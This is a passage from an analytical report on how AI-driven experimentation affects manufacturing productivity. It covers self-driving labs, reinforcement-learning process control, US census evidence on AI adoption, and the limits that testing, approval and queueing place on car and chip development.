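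An earlier campaign directed by people on the same equipment reached 70.9%, a better result than OPTIMA's, but took 50 experiments. By the time it had spent as much on materials as OPTIMA, it had reached 63.9%. OPTIMA's campaign cost 13% less overall, including about $110 for the language model, and used 39% as much starting material.

The two campaigns don't cleanly compare AI with no AI, because the people also used Bayesian optimisation. OPTIMA's yield was probably held down because it spent 14 experiments trying to both raise yield and save reagents, and only the last three on yield alone. Luck could also explain some of the gap, since each side ran only one campaign.

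The campaign lasted 128 hours. The equipment ran for 34 of them, and the agent worked for a little over two. The equipment was idle for the other 94 hours, mostly overnight and during a 45-hour stop to prepare hardware. Running the equipment without a break would have cut the campaign to just over a quarter of its length, while a faster agent would have made almost no difference.

### A very large number of recipes

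By far the largest of these studies is on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and lysate (the contents of broken-up cells) instead of in living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The system tested about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best one made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 a gram for the best published recipe.

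That recipe comes from *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations* (Olsen, Copeland and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025). The team tested 1,231 mixtures in about 175 hours of laboratory work. They chose some with factorial-style designs and statistical models, some with a machine-learning tool and many from their own expertise. Their recipe cut the cost of reagents (here, everything except the lysate and DNA) from $4,083 a gram for a standard recipe to $60. GPT-5's best recipe cut it to $26.

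Olsen and colleagues cut the reagent cost by more than 98% with 1,231 mixtures, while the robotic laboratory needed about 29 times as many to cut the remaining cost by 57%. That looks like steeply diminishing returns. The comparison is rough, because GPT-5 started from scratch and received the Olsen preprint only at the start of the fourth round. Many of its earlier trials therefore repeated work that had already been done.

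It is hard to tell how much of the 40% saving is due to GPT-5. Cost per gram fell because each litre of mixture produced 27% more protein and cost 23% less. Based on the published costs, about five-sixths of the fall in cost per litre came from using less lysate and DNA. Ginkgo's standard protocol set both amounts, so GPT-5 didn't choose them, although its recipes had to work with them.

The rise in protein also has several possible causes. Before the fourth round, staff switched to a different DNA design and improved the way they prepared lysate. GPT-5 also got internet access, data-analysis tools and the Olsen preprint for that round, and results jumped. Smith and colleagues compare their best mixture with a published recipe, not with mixtures that a chemist or a standard algorithm would have found using the same robots. The study therefore provides good evidence that the whole system works,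 but much weaker evidence about how much the model contributed.

GPT-5 needed about an hour per round to analyse the data and propose new experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The mixtures then usually incubated for 20 hours. Yet a round took a month on average, and about three weeks in the second half of the project. Most of that time must have gone on other tasks, such as working through dozens of plates, buying new ingredients and fixing the process. Human researchers could therefore have planned the experiments without slowing the project down much, although designing tens of thousands of mixtures by hand would have been a lot of work.

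OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one cell-free system, and that people still had to improve protocols and handle reagents. Smith and colleagues did try one of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins and detected nine, six of them in substantial amounts. The best recipe produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the plates that the robots used for screening, probably because less oxygen reaches the mixture in a plate. A factory would face a similar problem when moving a recipe from small tests to a full-sized tank.

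### Collecting data without stopping

Choosing trials better reduces the number needed, and some laboratories have also made each trial much shorter. In a flow reactor, chemicals react as they move through a tube. Researchers usually set the conditions, wait for the output to settle and then measure it. Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University explains in AIChE's *Speeding Up “Self-Driving” Labs* that a ten-minute reaction means waiting 20 to 30 minutes for each measurement.

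Abolhasani's group changes the conditions continuously and takes a measurement about every half second according to Labcompare's *Study*. A reading taken while conditions are changing doesn't directly show what any one fixed setting would produce. *Intelligent Flow Chemistry*, Alsaiari's dissertation from the group, describes solving this by translating the readings into the results that a settled reaction would have given.

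NC State's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025) reports a technique that collects at least ten times as much data as earlier ones. The comparison was with a self-driving laboratory that waited for each reaction to settle, so this gain is in addition to whatever the software saves by choosing experiments well. Measuring every half second instead of every 20 minutes would give 2,400 times as many readings, but readings so close together mostly repeat each other, which is presumably why the claimed gain is much smaller.

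Some chemical plants might be able to copy this, since they also run continuously and have sensors in the pipes. It wouldn't work for a process whose result appears only at the end, such as making a battery that has to survive hundreds of charges. A plant would also have to sell or throw away whatever it made while the conditions were changing.

Companies are interested in closed-loop experimentation, but they publish few figures. In December 2025, the University of Manchester and the consumer-goods company Unilever announced a self-driving laboratory that combines AI with physical models of the process and picks only the most valuable experiments. Chemical Online's *AI-Powered 'Self-Driving' Labs Accelerating Chemical Process Innovation* (2025), which carries the university's announcement, says that the system reduces the number of tests and speeds up development and scale-up, but gives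 neither the number of trials nor a comparison with Unilever's previous methods. The announcement therefore shows little more than that a large manufacturer thinks the approach is worth trying.

### Tuning a process and inventing one

In nearly all of these studies, people decided which settings could vary, over what range, and what counted as a good result, and the AI searched within those limits. This is process improvement in a narrow sense, and success at it doesn't imply that the same system could come up with a new process.

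The agents did sometimes suggest going beyond the ingredients they were given. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 extra ingredients for the protein mixtures, and several ended up in the best recipes. Before it received the preprint, it had already suggested some ingredients that were also central to Olsen and colleagues' recipe, including ribose and a cheaper form of the building blocks for RNA. In a second test, OPTIMA had to mix ethanol and a detergent so that droplets met a surface at an angle of 65 degrees. It reduced the angle from 71.4 to 67.8 degrees, inferred that these two ingredients probably couldn't reach the target, and recommended changing them instead of tuning the mixture further.

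A good engineer would do the same, and advice like this could save a plant many wasted trials. But adding known ingredients to a known type of mixture is far from inventing cell-free protein synthesis. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) reports a test of invention in AI research itself. Two models with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments achieved only 15% and 2% of the gain from a training method that people had recently invented.

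Some people in the industry think that more experiments won't close this gap. Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of the start-up Lila Sciences, told Scientific American (*The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*) that most Nobel-level discoveries are limited by intelligence, not by the number of experiments. Beam thinks brute force will produce a slightly better drug but not the next breakthrough. Lila sells AI for scientific reasoning, so he has an interest in promoting this view. But process improvement consists mostly of making existing things slightly better, so a factory could benefit a great deal from AI that never makes a breakthrough.

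### Checking the results

The best-known failure in the field came from the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix and bake powders around the clock to make new materials, and an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments. In 2023 its researchers reported in Nature that the lab had made dozens of new materials by itself in a matter of days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and a correction to the paper followed.

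The A-Lab now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American, but people still have to verify and interpret the results. If checking used to take a tenth of the total time and people still do it at the old speed, the whole process becomes only about nine times faster, by Amdahl's law.

This problem is easier in factories. It can take an expert to decide whether a powder is a new compound, but a plant can check a new setting by running it again and measuring the yield. But someone has to make that check. In one set of ten runs on the simulated deposition reactor, Yanguas-Gil's agent finished three times by recommending dose times it had never tried, and in another set it did so four times.

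Some errors are obvious. Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed in the six main rounds of the protein study. In one, a unit-conversion error filled every well with only glucose and ribose. The plate produced no protein, so researchers were unlikely to mistake the mixture for a good recipe.

Errors that look like real data can do more damage. In OPTIMA's droplet test, the control program recorded any failed measurement as an angle of 180 degrees, the worst possible score. The first failure was a mixture with 60% ethanol, which the equipment couldn't make. The next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol, although the best mixtures had much more. Then a light behind the droplet moved slightly and the camera could no longer find the droplet's edge, so two promising mixtures also scored 180.

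When OPTIMA reviewed the results, it found that the program should have treated failures as missing data, and it restarted the search using the 18 valid measurements. But it could not detect that the light had moved, so a person had to find the problem. The equipment takes about one measurement a minute, so the detour took little time. On a production line where each trial takes days, a loose sensor could waste weeks before anyone noticed.

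## Evidence from working factories

### Why a live line is harder to experiment on

A factory has to sell what it makes, so it can't discard failed samples as freely as a laboratory can. Changing the settings takes time out of production, and worse settings produce scrap. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, give the example of software that starts from fairly good settings and tries different ones on each new unit. The plant may eventually make more, but it loses output while the software experiments.

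Suppose the average trial loses a tenth of a day's output, and one trial in ten finds a change that raises output by 1% from then on. Each success then takes a full day's output in trials, so the plant needs 100 days at the better settings to recover the loss. Software that doubles the success rate cuts this to 50 days, but software that only runs the same trials faster leaves it at 100. With the faster software, a plant that will stop making the product in three months would still lose more output than it gained.

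Some trials are too dangerous to run, and some changes need approval. A US drug maker that makes a major change to how it produces an approved drug must get the Food and Drug Administration's approval before selling drugs made the new way. Carmakers commonly require suppliers to resubmit a part for approval after changing its production process. If approval takes four months, cutting a two-week trial to one day shortens the total time by only about a tenth.

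Results are also harder to interpret. Engineers at the memory-chip maker SK hynix (2023) explain that measuring the film on every wafer would take too long, so chip plants normally measure only a sample. The equipment also drifts as it runs, and its behaviour can change suddenly after maintenance. If quality improves the day after an engineer raises the temperature, the cause could be the new temperature or recent maintenance. Switching back and forth between the old and new settings would show which it was, but it takes more batches.

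### AI that adjusts live processes

Plants that let AI control a process can avoid many of these problems by doing the trial and error away from the real equipment. The best-documented case is a distillation column at ENEOS Materials in Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Conventional automatic controllers couldn't keep the liquid in the column at a stable level while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes. ENEOS and the control-system maker Yokogawa used plant data to build a simulator, then used it to train an AI by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score.

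For the next six months, operators reviewed the AI's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored. The AI then ran the column by itself for 35 days in early 2022. Operators never took over during that time, and all the product met its specification. The AI has been in use for more than four years. It works within fixed limits, the plant's existing alarms and automatic shutdowns stay on, and operators can turn the AI off.

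Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control. The comparison covers only the steam operators had used to maintain the liquid level, so the percentage saving for the whole plant must be smaller. The same trained model stayed in use after the plant made modifications during a maintenance shutdown. This is good evidence that the AI is robust, but it also suggests the saving was a one-time gain, since the AI wasn't continuing to search for better ways to run the column.

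Yokogawa took a similar approach at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where AI agents control the unit that removes acidic gases. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reports the companies' initial results, in which use of steam and amine (the solvent that absorbs the gases) fell by 10–15% and electricity use fell by about 5%. The companies were still evaluating the system in detail when they released these figures.

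SK hynix uses AI mainly to fix the measurement problem. Software from Gauss Labs, a start-up it invested in, estimates the thickness of the film on every wafer from sensor readings such as pressure, temperature and gas flow. A separate control program uses these estimates to adjust the process for individual wafers. According to SK hynix, variability fell by 21.5% on average after it introduced the software in December 2022. Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Introduces AI-Based Semiconductor Measurement Achievements with Gauss Labs* reports a later figure of about 29%, after the software had assessed more than 50 million wafers. The company says yield also rose, but doesn't say by how much. It now also uses a related tool in production to detect abnormal results and find their causes (SK hynix, 2026).

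Less variability also makes trials shorter. If the company's figures refer to the standard deviation, and variability falls as much in trials as in ordinary production, a 21.5% fall cuts the number of wafers needed to detect a given improvement by about 38%, and a 29% fall cuts it by about half.

*Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a system that retrains several competing control models and picks the best one. In plants that have used the system since 2023, the paper reports a 28–45% rise in Cpk, a standard index of how comfortably a process stays within its specification. If the average result didn't move, the standard deviation fell by 22–31%, much like at SK hynix. But the comparison is with an uncontrolled process, which is an easy baseline to beat. Operators also rejected 23% of the control policies that had passed the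 accuracy tests, until the developers added a measure of operator trust to the selection process.

All these figures come from those who sell, use or develop the software, and results from unsuccessful installations are less likely to be published. Reading the figures as percentages of total cost would also overstate the effect on productivity. If steam and solvent make up 20% of a plant's costs, using 15% less of each lowers total cost by 3%.

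### What happened to American plants that adopted AI

Census data are less vulnerable to this selection because they include plants where AI did badly. McElheran and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a mandatory survey of manufacturing plants for 2021. Their main sample has about 28,500 plants, which on average are 29 years old and have about 170 employees. A second dataset follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, with growth figures up to 2021.

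The Bureau defined AI as a machine-based system that learns about its environment and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. It asked about uses such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and about technologies such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots. About 23% of plants used some form of AI in 2021, but most of them used it for only a small part of their work. Managers most often mentioned cost as a barrier (43%), followed by having no use for AI (28%) and a lack of expertise (12%).

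McElheran and colleagues combine the answers into an index of AI use and estimate the difference in productivity between plants or firms whose scores are one standard deviation apart. The estimates vary greatly with the method.

| Comparison | Difference in productivity for one standard deviation more AI use |
|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021 | 1.3% lower TFP |
| Plants in 2021, using managers' answers about expertise | 44% lower TFP |
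| Changes within firms, 2012–2017 | about 2% lower |
| Growth of the same firms, 2017–2021 | 0.3% higher labour productivity growth over four years |

Plants that use more AI are more productive, but the difference disappears once the researchers allow for size and industry. After they also allow for management, the age of the plant and its capital, AI users are 1.3% less productive. Plants may still differ in ways that the census doesn't measure. If good managers are keener on AI, for instance, the comparison would understate the harm AI does.

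The second method tries to avoid this problem by using something that affects AI use but, ideally, has no other effect on productivity. McElheran and colleagues use whether a plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier. Plants whose managers didn't name it used slightly more AI, by 0.083 standard deviations, and had about 6% lower labour productivity. If AI is the only reason for that gap, scaling it to a full standard deviation of AI use gives a fall of about 54% in labour productivity. The same calculation for TFP gives a fall of 44%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 13% to 65%.

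This division also multiplies any error by 12. For example, managers of badly run plants might be less likely to notice that they lack expertise. If that accounted for a productivity gap of just 2%, it would show up as a loss of more than 20% from AI. McElheran and colleagues checked for this kind of problem. In workshops that make small custom batches, and in firms with only one plant, the answer about expertise doesn't predict AI use. It doesn't predict significantly lower productivity there either, as we would expect if it affects productivity only through AI use.

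Even if the 44% is right, it describes only plants that adopted AI only because expertise wasn't an obstacle. These plants make up about 3% of the sample and tend to have less of their information in digital form, so they aren't typical adopters. The third comparison is probably a better guide to the average, because it follows the same firms over time and so removes permanent differences between them. It gives a loss of around 2%.

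### The later gains

McElheran and colleagues interpret the results as a J-curve, in which productivity first falls while a business reorganises around a new technology and later rises above its old level. Between 2017 and 2021, employment growth was 0.8 percentage points higher at firms with one standard deviation more AI use, while employment across the whole sector fell by 1.5%. These firms' revenue and labour productivity also grew faster.

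The rise is much smaller than a J-shaped curve would suggest. Labour productivity gained 0.3% over four years, less than a fifth of the earlier loss of about 2%, although the two figures use slightly different measures of productivity. The sample also includes only firms that survived to 2021, which probably makes the later growth look better than it was. McElheran and colleagues can't say when the average adopter breaks even, or show that it has done so.

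The effect varied greatly with a firm's age. In the comparison from 2012 to 2017, the estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use raised productivity by about 3% at a five-year-old firm, but lowered it by about 2% at a 25-year-old firm and 4% at a 50-year-old one. The effect turned from positive to negative at about age 13. Young firms also gained more over the next four years, with labour productivity growth about 1.1% higher at age five but only 0.3% higher at 25.

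Older plants seem to lose more partly because they abandon successful management routines. At plants at least 25 years old, heavier AI use was associated with much less structured management, especially fewer reviews of production figures by ordinary workers, and with fewer workers knowing the production targets. The car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied relied on this kind of routine, with workers reporting problems on whiteboards so that engineers could fix them. An old plant that replaces these routines with software could lose information that the software doesn't contain.

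McElheran and colleagues estimate a total TFP loss of 68% at older plants, and a 32% loss from worse management. Because losses compound, management accounts for about a third of the total, rather than the roughly half they attribute to it by comparing the two percentages directly. A plant that loses 32% of its productivity has 68% left, and has to lose more than half of that to end up 68% down. These estimates come from the method that uses answers about expertise, so their size is very uncertain.

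Other changes are consistent with a disruptive reorganisation. By the same method, AI use led plants to hold more half-finished goods, buy more robots and employ fewer people. We would expect managers who don't yet trust a new system to keep extra half-finished stock in case it fails. Plants that continuously produce a few products had smaller losses, which were not statistically distinguishable from zero. This makes sense if AI learns best from repetitive processes, and such plants also suit automated tuning.

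These data are a poor guide to what AI could do now. They predate the modern chatbots that arrived in late 2022, let alone agents that can plan experiments. They also cover AI of every kind, including sales forecasting, so many of the plants may not have been using it to try out new settings. The finding that reorganisation takes time and can do harm, especially at old plants, will probably hold up better. Better AI would reduce some of these difficulties, for example by needing less training data, but it wouldn't by itself stop a plant from abandoning useful tools such as whiteboards.

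### More recent data

No comparable study has yet measured productivity at plants that use current AI agents. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) still use the 2021 survey. They report that a plant's use of cloud computing and predictive software predicts whether it adopts AI, but its earlier productivity doesn't.

Newer surveys measure how many firms use AI, but provide little evidence about its effects on production. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms used AI in April 2026, and that manufacturing lagged behind sectors such as finance and information. Among firms that used AI, 52% used it for sales and marketing, while production was one of the least common uses.

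*AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026), a trade-press report on a software vendor's analysis of the same census survey, says that 87% of manufacturers still don't use AI. The fourfold rise in the title may partly reflect a change in the survey question. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI used in producing goods or services, but it now asks about AI used in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A manufacturer that uses a chatbot to write advertisements is therefore more likely to answer yes than before.

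The most relevant recent figures come from Japan's machinery industry, where 34% of workers used AI at the end of 2025, most commonly in research and development, according to *Productivity Dynamics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. On average, users applied it to 12% of their tasks and became 4% more productive as a result. The study projects that AI will add 0.3–0.4 percentage points a year to the industry's labour productivity growth over the next several years. These gains come mostly from saving time on existing tasks. If AI also makes research and development more effective, the gain could be larger, but the 4% figure wouldn't include that.

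### How well AI agents decide

*Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the jobs that researchers want language-model agents to do in industry. On the factory floor, these include rescheduling work after a machine breaks down, recommending welding currents or moulding temperatures, and tracing a defect back to its cause. It ranks agents on five levels, from assistants that look up documents to systems that improve their own methods through experience. Agents at the middle level do a complete job, such as diagnosing faults in a complex machine, usually with a person confirming any decision that affects safety.

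Most industrial uses are still at an early stage and often follow a workflow that people set in advance. Ren and colleagues consider current agents especially limited at process decisions and control, the tasks that matter most for faster optimisation. Their reasons include unreliable decisions, poor understanding of industrial data, and difficulty with long tasks in which an early mistake affects every later step.

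AI looks nearly ready for some of the narrower tasks. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes a small language model that tunes PID controllers, the standard devices that keep a temperature or flow at its target. Once trained for the task, the model usually gave a good enough recommendation on its first try, and it can run on a single graphics chip. But the benchmark left out measurement noise, limits on how far valves can move and errors in the model of the plant, so it doesn't show the method would work in a real plant.

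Running a whole factory is much harder. *Factory-simulator* (Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna, 2026) simulates an electronics factory with three products, four production lines, four suppliers and four customers. In November 2026 the researchers put three AI agents in charge of it, one to plan, one to buy materials and one to review the decisions. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra at a low reasoning setting. The researchers compared the agents with a conventional optimisation program that makes a new plan each period from the information available at the time.

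| Market | Controller | Profit | Orders delivered on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | AI agents | 552,000 | 22% |
| Steady | Optimisation program | 869,000 | 66% |
| Chip shortage | AI agents, first run | 204,000 | 18% |
| Chip shortage | AI agents, second run | −8,000 | 15% |
| Chip shortage | Optimisation program | 179,000 | 37% |

In the steady market, the agents earned 36% less than the optimisation program. They did far better than a program that planned only for the current period, which lost 433,000, so they were doing some useful planning. In the shortage, the agents made more profit than the optimisation program in the first run but made a loss in the second, although they faced the same events both times. A factory owner would worry about that inconsistency as much as about the average result.

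Wodecki and colleagues acknowledge that three full-length runs are too few to rank the controllers. The agents might also have done much better with more reasoning or a stronger model, and their task was buying, scheduling and shipping, not tuning a machine. Where a conventional program already makes decisions well, it would probably make more sense for the agent to run that program and handle whatever its designers didn't expect. Laboratory systems that combine a language model with Bayesian optimisation already divide the work similarly.

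### Better methods without AI

Two field experiments from before the current wave of AI offer evidence on whether, if AI got very good at finding improvements, factories would use them. In both experiments, researchers gave firms better methods for free.

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with large textile firms in India. Consultants spent months at a randomly chosen group of plants, helping them adopt routines such as recording defects and their causes, servicing machines on schedule and tracking stock. In the first year, productivity at these plants rose by 17% compared with the control plants, equivalent to about eight years of growth at 2%. Within three years, the firms that received help had also opened more plants.

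The firms seem not to have adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Some owners hadn't heard of them, and others didn't believe they would be profitable. An AI adviser could provide the same information for almost nothing, and could use each plant's own data to show owners the likely gains. But the consultants also spent a long time at the plants making sure people followed the routines, which is harder to automate.

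Bloom and some of the same colleagues returned to the plants about nine years after the experiment. The plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were short of time. They were still well ahead of the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants within the same firm, but few had spread between firms.

The 17% gain was catch-up growth, since the practices were already standard in well-run factories elsewhere. But McElheran and colleagues also use the experiment's results to estimate how much older American plants lose when they give up structured management. They calculate from those results that a one-standard-deviation improvement in management raises a plant's TFP by about 60%.

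In the second experiment, most firms that were given a better method did not use it. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, studied football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, where workers use a metal die to cut pentagons out of sheets of artificial leather. The researchers designed a die that fits more pentagons onto each sheet and gave it to a random group of firms. The die would have saved nearly all of these firms money, but very few were using it after 15 months.

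The workers who cut the pentagons had good reason to resist the new die. Firms typically paid them by the piece, so they gained nothing from wasting less material, and the die slowed them down at first. Some told the owners that it didn't work well. The researchers then offered one cutter and one printer at each firm about a month's earnings if they could show the owner that they knew how to use the new technology. Although this was a small sum for the firm, it led significantly more firms to adopt the die.

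An AI could probably have designed that die in minutes, but that would not have changed the workers' pay. The same problem could affect automated experiments in richer countries. Software that learns from a production line depends on operators to report faults honestly, run trials properly and give new settings a fair chance. They have little reason to do so if the trials lower their bonuses or threaten their jobs. By contrast, crews at the steel melt shop earned a bonus for higher output while they made their small adjustments. Operators can also be right to object, since they may know about a risk that the software has not detected. Managers would find it easier to tell sensible objections from self-interested ones if the plant paid people for useful trials, including those that fail.

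## Records of product launches, production ramp-up and scale-up

Before a plant can tune a process, someone has to design the product, make the tools, build or refit a factory and get the line running. These steps often take years, and they determine how often plants get something new to improve. AI could make the decisions involved much faster, but the rest of the time is spent on physical work or waiting for approval.

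### Why Chinese carmakers are faster

Chinese companies now develop cars in about half the time their foreign rivals need. McKinsey's *Automotive product development* puts the time from concept to launch at roughly 24 months for China's new electric-car makers, against 40 to 50 months or more for other companies. Mwanaspoti's *How China’s new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla*, a reprint of a Reuters investigation, reports that some Chinese models take as little as 18 months. Toyota takes four years and typically builds six prototype versions of a model.

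These comparisons aren't exact, because some new models reuse more of an existing car than others. Renault set out to develop its electric Twingo in 100 weeks, about half as long as its cars took a few years ago. But the Twingo shares a platform and many parts with the Renault 5, which took three years, according to Autocar's *How Renault has made a new Twingo in 100 weeks*.

McKinsey estimates how much time each of the faster companies' practices saves.

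| Practice | Months saved |
|---|---|
| More simulation and fewer physical prototypes | 9–11 |
| Developing software separately from hardware | 3–10 |
| Making more parts in-house and working closely with suppliers | 3–4 |
| Starting on tooling earlier and using cheap temporary tools | 1–4 |
| Fewer models and more shared parts | 1–3 |
| Small management teams that decide quickly | 1–3 |

The savings add up to 18 to 35 months, while the gap between the two groups is 16 to 26 months, so some of the savings probably overlap. They are estimates from company announcements and interviews. AI can contribute most directly to the first row. Chinese companies do 65% of their testing with simulation and virtual prototypes, compared with 40–50% elsewhere. Most of the other rows describe ways of organising work that don't need AI.

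Some Western carmakers seem to lose a lot of time to their own procedures. In October 2023 the Chinese carmaker Chery decided that the Omoda 5, designed for smooth Chinese streets, needed a different suspension and steering for Europe. Six weeks later it was shipping cars with new steering, brakes, dampers and tyres. The engineer in charge, who used to work for an Italian carmaker, told Reuters that a Western company would need well over a year. If that's right, most of the Western company's year is spent on something other than the physical work. Another engineer recalled changing the colour of the trees on a Volkswagen navigation screen. Volkswagen's rules required 25,000 km of road tests for each of three markets, so the change required 75,000 km of driving. AI could have changed the colour in seconds, but the road tests would still have been required unless Volkswagen changed its rules.

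Chinese companies also put more working hours into each month. Chery's chief engineer for international brands says that employees of Chinese carmakers often work six 12-hour days a week, which is 80% more than a 40-hour week. Longer hours get a car to market sooner without raising output per hour, so a shorter development time doesn't necessarily mean higher productivity. Long hours don't explain everything, though. Renault used a development centre in China for the Twingo and estimates that doing so reduced costs by 40% compared with its traditional process, according to DW. Lower Chinese wages presumably account for part of that saving.

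Frequent new models also have drawbacks. Suppose the tools for a model cost $100 million and the company sells 100,000 cars a year. The tools then cost $125 per car if the model lasts eight years, but $500 if it lasts two. Short runs also leave less time to fix faults. The car plant that Levitt and colleagues studied took eight weeks to eliminate most defects after a redesign, which matters little over six years of production but more over two.

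### Road tests, winters and approval

Testing less accounts for some of the time that Chinese companies save. Chinese electric-car makers drive about 600,000 km in durability tests, while foreign brands typically drive about 3 million, according to research by the consultancy AlixPartners, reported by TechSpot. The effect on quality is disputed. Chinese cars have consistently earned top ratings in European crash tests, but those tests are a poor guide to how a car will age. In July 2026 Chinese regulators inspected the carmaker Aion, days after reports that batteries in some of its models were failing at 150,000 km, according to *China Is Developing Cars So Quickly That Regulators Fear Safety Risks*, a Bloomberg story syndicated by NDTV.

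In October 2026 four Chinese regulators proposed stricter rules for approving new car models. Gasgoo's *China to Tighten Vehicle Approval Rules* (2026) reports that carmakers would have to drive at least 30,000 km in reliability tests and spend at least a year on environmental validation, covering two winters and one summer. The rules would apply to new models submitted for approval from January 2027. Companies could replace road tests with simulation only where simulation is no less effective, according to Yicai Global's *China Drafts Tighter Innovative Design, R&D Testing Rules for Cars* (2026).

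The distance is the easier requirement to meet. At 500 km a day, one car covers 30,000 km in two months, and a company can cover more distance by using more cars. But however many cars the company uses, a prototype that is ready in April has to wait until about December for its first winter, so it finishes validation no earlier than one that is ready in November. Under these rules, AI that shortened the design stage by seven months could bring the launch forward by a year or not at all, depending on the season.

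The physical work before production also limits how quickly a product can launch. Nissan's chief financial officer told the Financial Times, according to TechSpot, that about 12 months of "incompressible time" remain between a digital model and physical production. That may not be the minimum, because companies can overlap the stages. Renault's plant in Slovenia, for example, began assembling the Twingo's production line before the last prototypes were finished.

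So far, the measured savings from AI in the car industry are small. Nissan used Monolith's software to learn from its past tests of chassis bolts, going back to 1992. This cut the physical tests for the new Leaf from six months to five, according to Nick Carey of Reuters. Nissan hopes to cut this to three months, and to reduce all its testing by 20%. One month is less than 2% of a five-year programme, and saving it brings the launch forward only if nothing else is delaying the car.

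Simulation has a bigger effect. Renault has cut the number of physical prototypes it needs by 53%, and it estimates that this alone has helped shorten development by nearly a year. Renault also has an AI tool that turns a designer's sketch into a rough 3D model in seconds, a job that used to take a modelling team one or two days. The tool lets designers try more ideas, but it would have to replace more than a hundred such jobs, done one after another, to save as much time as the cut in prototypes.

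The car design company IAT and China's carmakers' association estimate that AI could cut the Chinese standard from about 24 months to 18. IAT's business gives it reason to be optimistic, and the estimate came before the October proposal.

### Chips spend most of their time waiting

A chip plant builds up each wafer in layers, printing each layer's pattern through a mask. The engineering site EmbeddedRelated quotes figures on production times that the Semiconductor Industry Association published in 2021. Making a finished wafer takes 12 weeks on average, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, and packaging and testing the chips can take another six weeks. Engineers also need around 24 more weeks to perfect a new process and raise its yield, the share of chips that work.

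Wafers spend most of those weeks in queues. In a simple queueing model, the average time a wafer spends at a machine, including the wait, is the processing time divided by (1 − u), where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. A one-hour step therefore takes ten hours on average if the machine is busy 90% of the time, and five hours if it is busy 80% of the time. A plant could halve the time by processing 11% fewer wafers, but few owners want to leave such expensive machines idle.

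This makes it hard to predict what AI would do to production times. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites an industry estimate that AI increases equipment throughput by about 3–5% in selected uses. In the queueing model, making a machine 5% faster cuts the time per wafer by a third if the machine was 90% busy and the number of wafers stays the same. But a plant with plenty of orders would probably start more wafers instead, and each wafer would then take nearly as long as before. History also suggests that better equipment may not shorten production times. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, Robert Leachman of the University of California at Berkeley explains that chips take much longer to make than they used to, despite better tools and better-run factories, because they have become more complex.

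Long production times slow learning because engineers develop a new process by running experiments on one batch of wafers after another. An industry veteran estimates that one generation of chips takes about six of these learning cycles. Suppose a chip has 80 layers and the plant needs 1.5 days per layer, which is within the usual range. Each batch then takes about 17 weeks to make, and analysing the results and planning the next batch adds perhaps two weeks.

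| Change | Time for the whole development |
|---|---|
| None: six cycles of 19 weeks | 115 weeks |
| Analysis and planning take no time | 103 weeks |
| Better choices mean four cycles instead of six | 77 weeks |
| The plant needs 0.8 days per layer, like the best ones | 67 weeks |

Each row changes only one thing. The totals are probably too high, because real plants save time with partial tests, but the order of the savings is still informative. Doing the analysis instantly saves 12 weeks, while needing two fewer cycles saves 38. The largest saving, 48 weeks, comes from a speed that the best plants had reached by 2017.

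Software has sped up some of the preparation for chipmaking. Before a plant can make a mask, computers have to correct its pattern for the way light blurs at very small scales. *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (2026) reports that faster hardware and software made this calculation 34 times faster on average, and that adding AI raised the speed-up to 57 times. AI provided a better starting point, which halved the number of rounds the calculation needed. AI therefore contributed a factor of about 1.7 on top of the 34 from conventional computing. Wang points out that these gains don't move wafers through the plant any faster.

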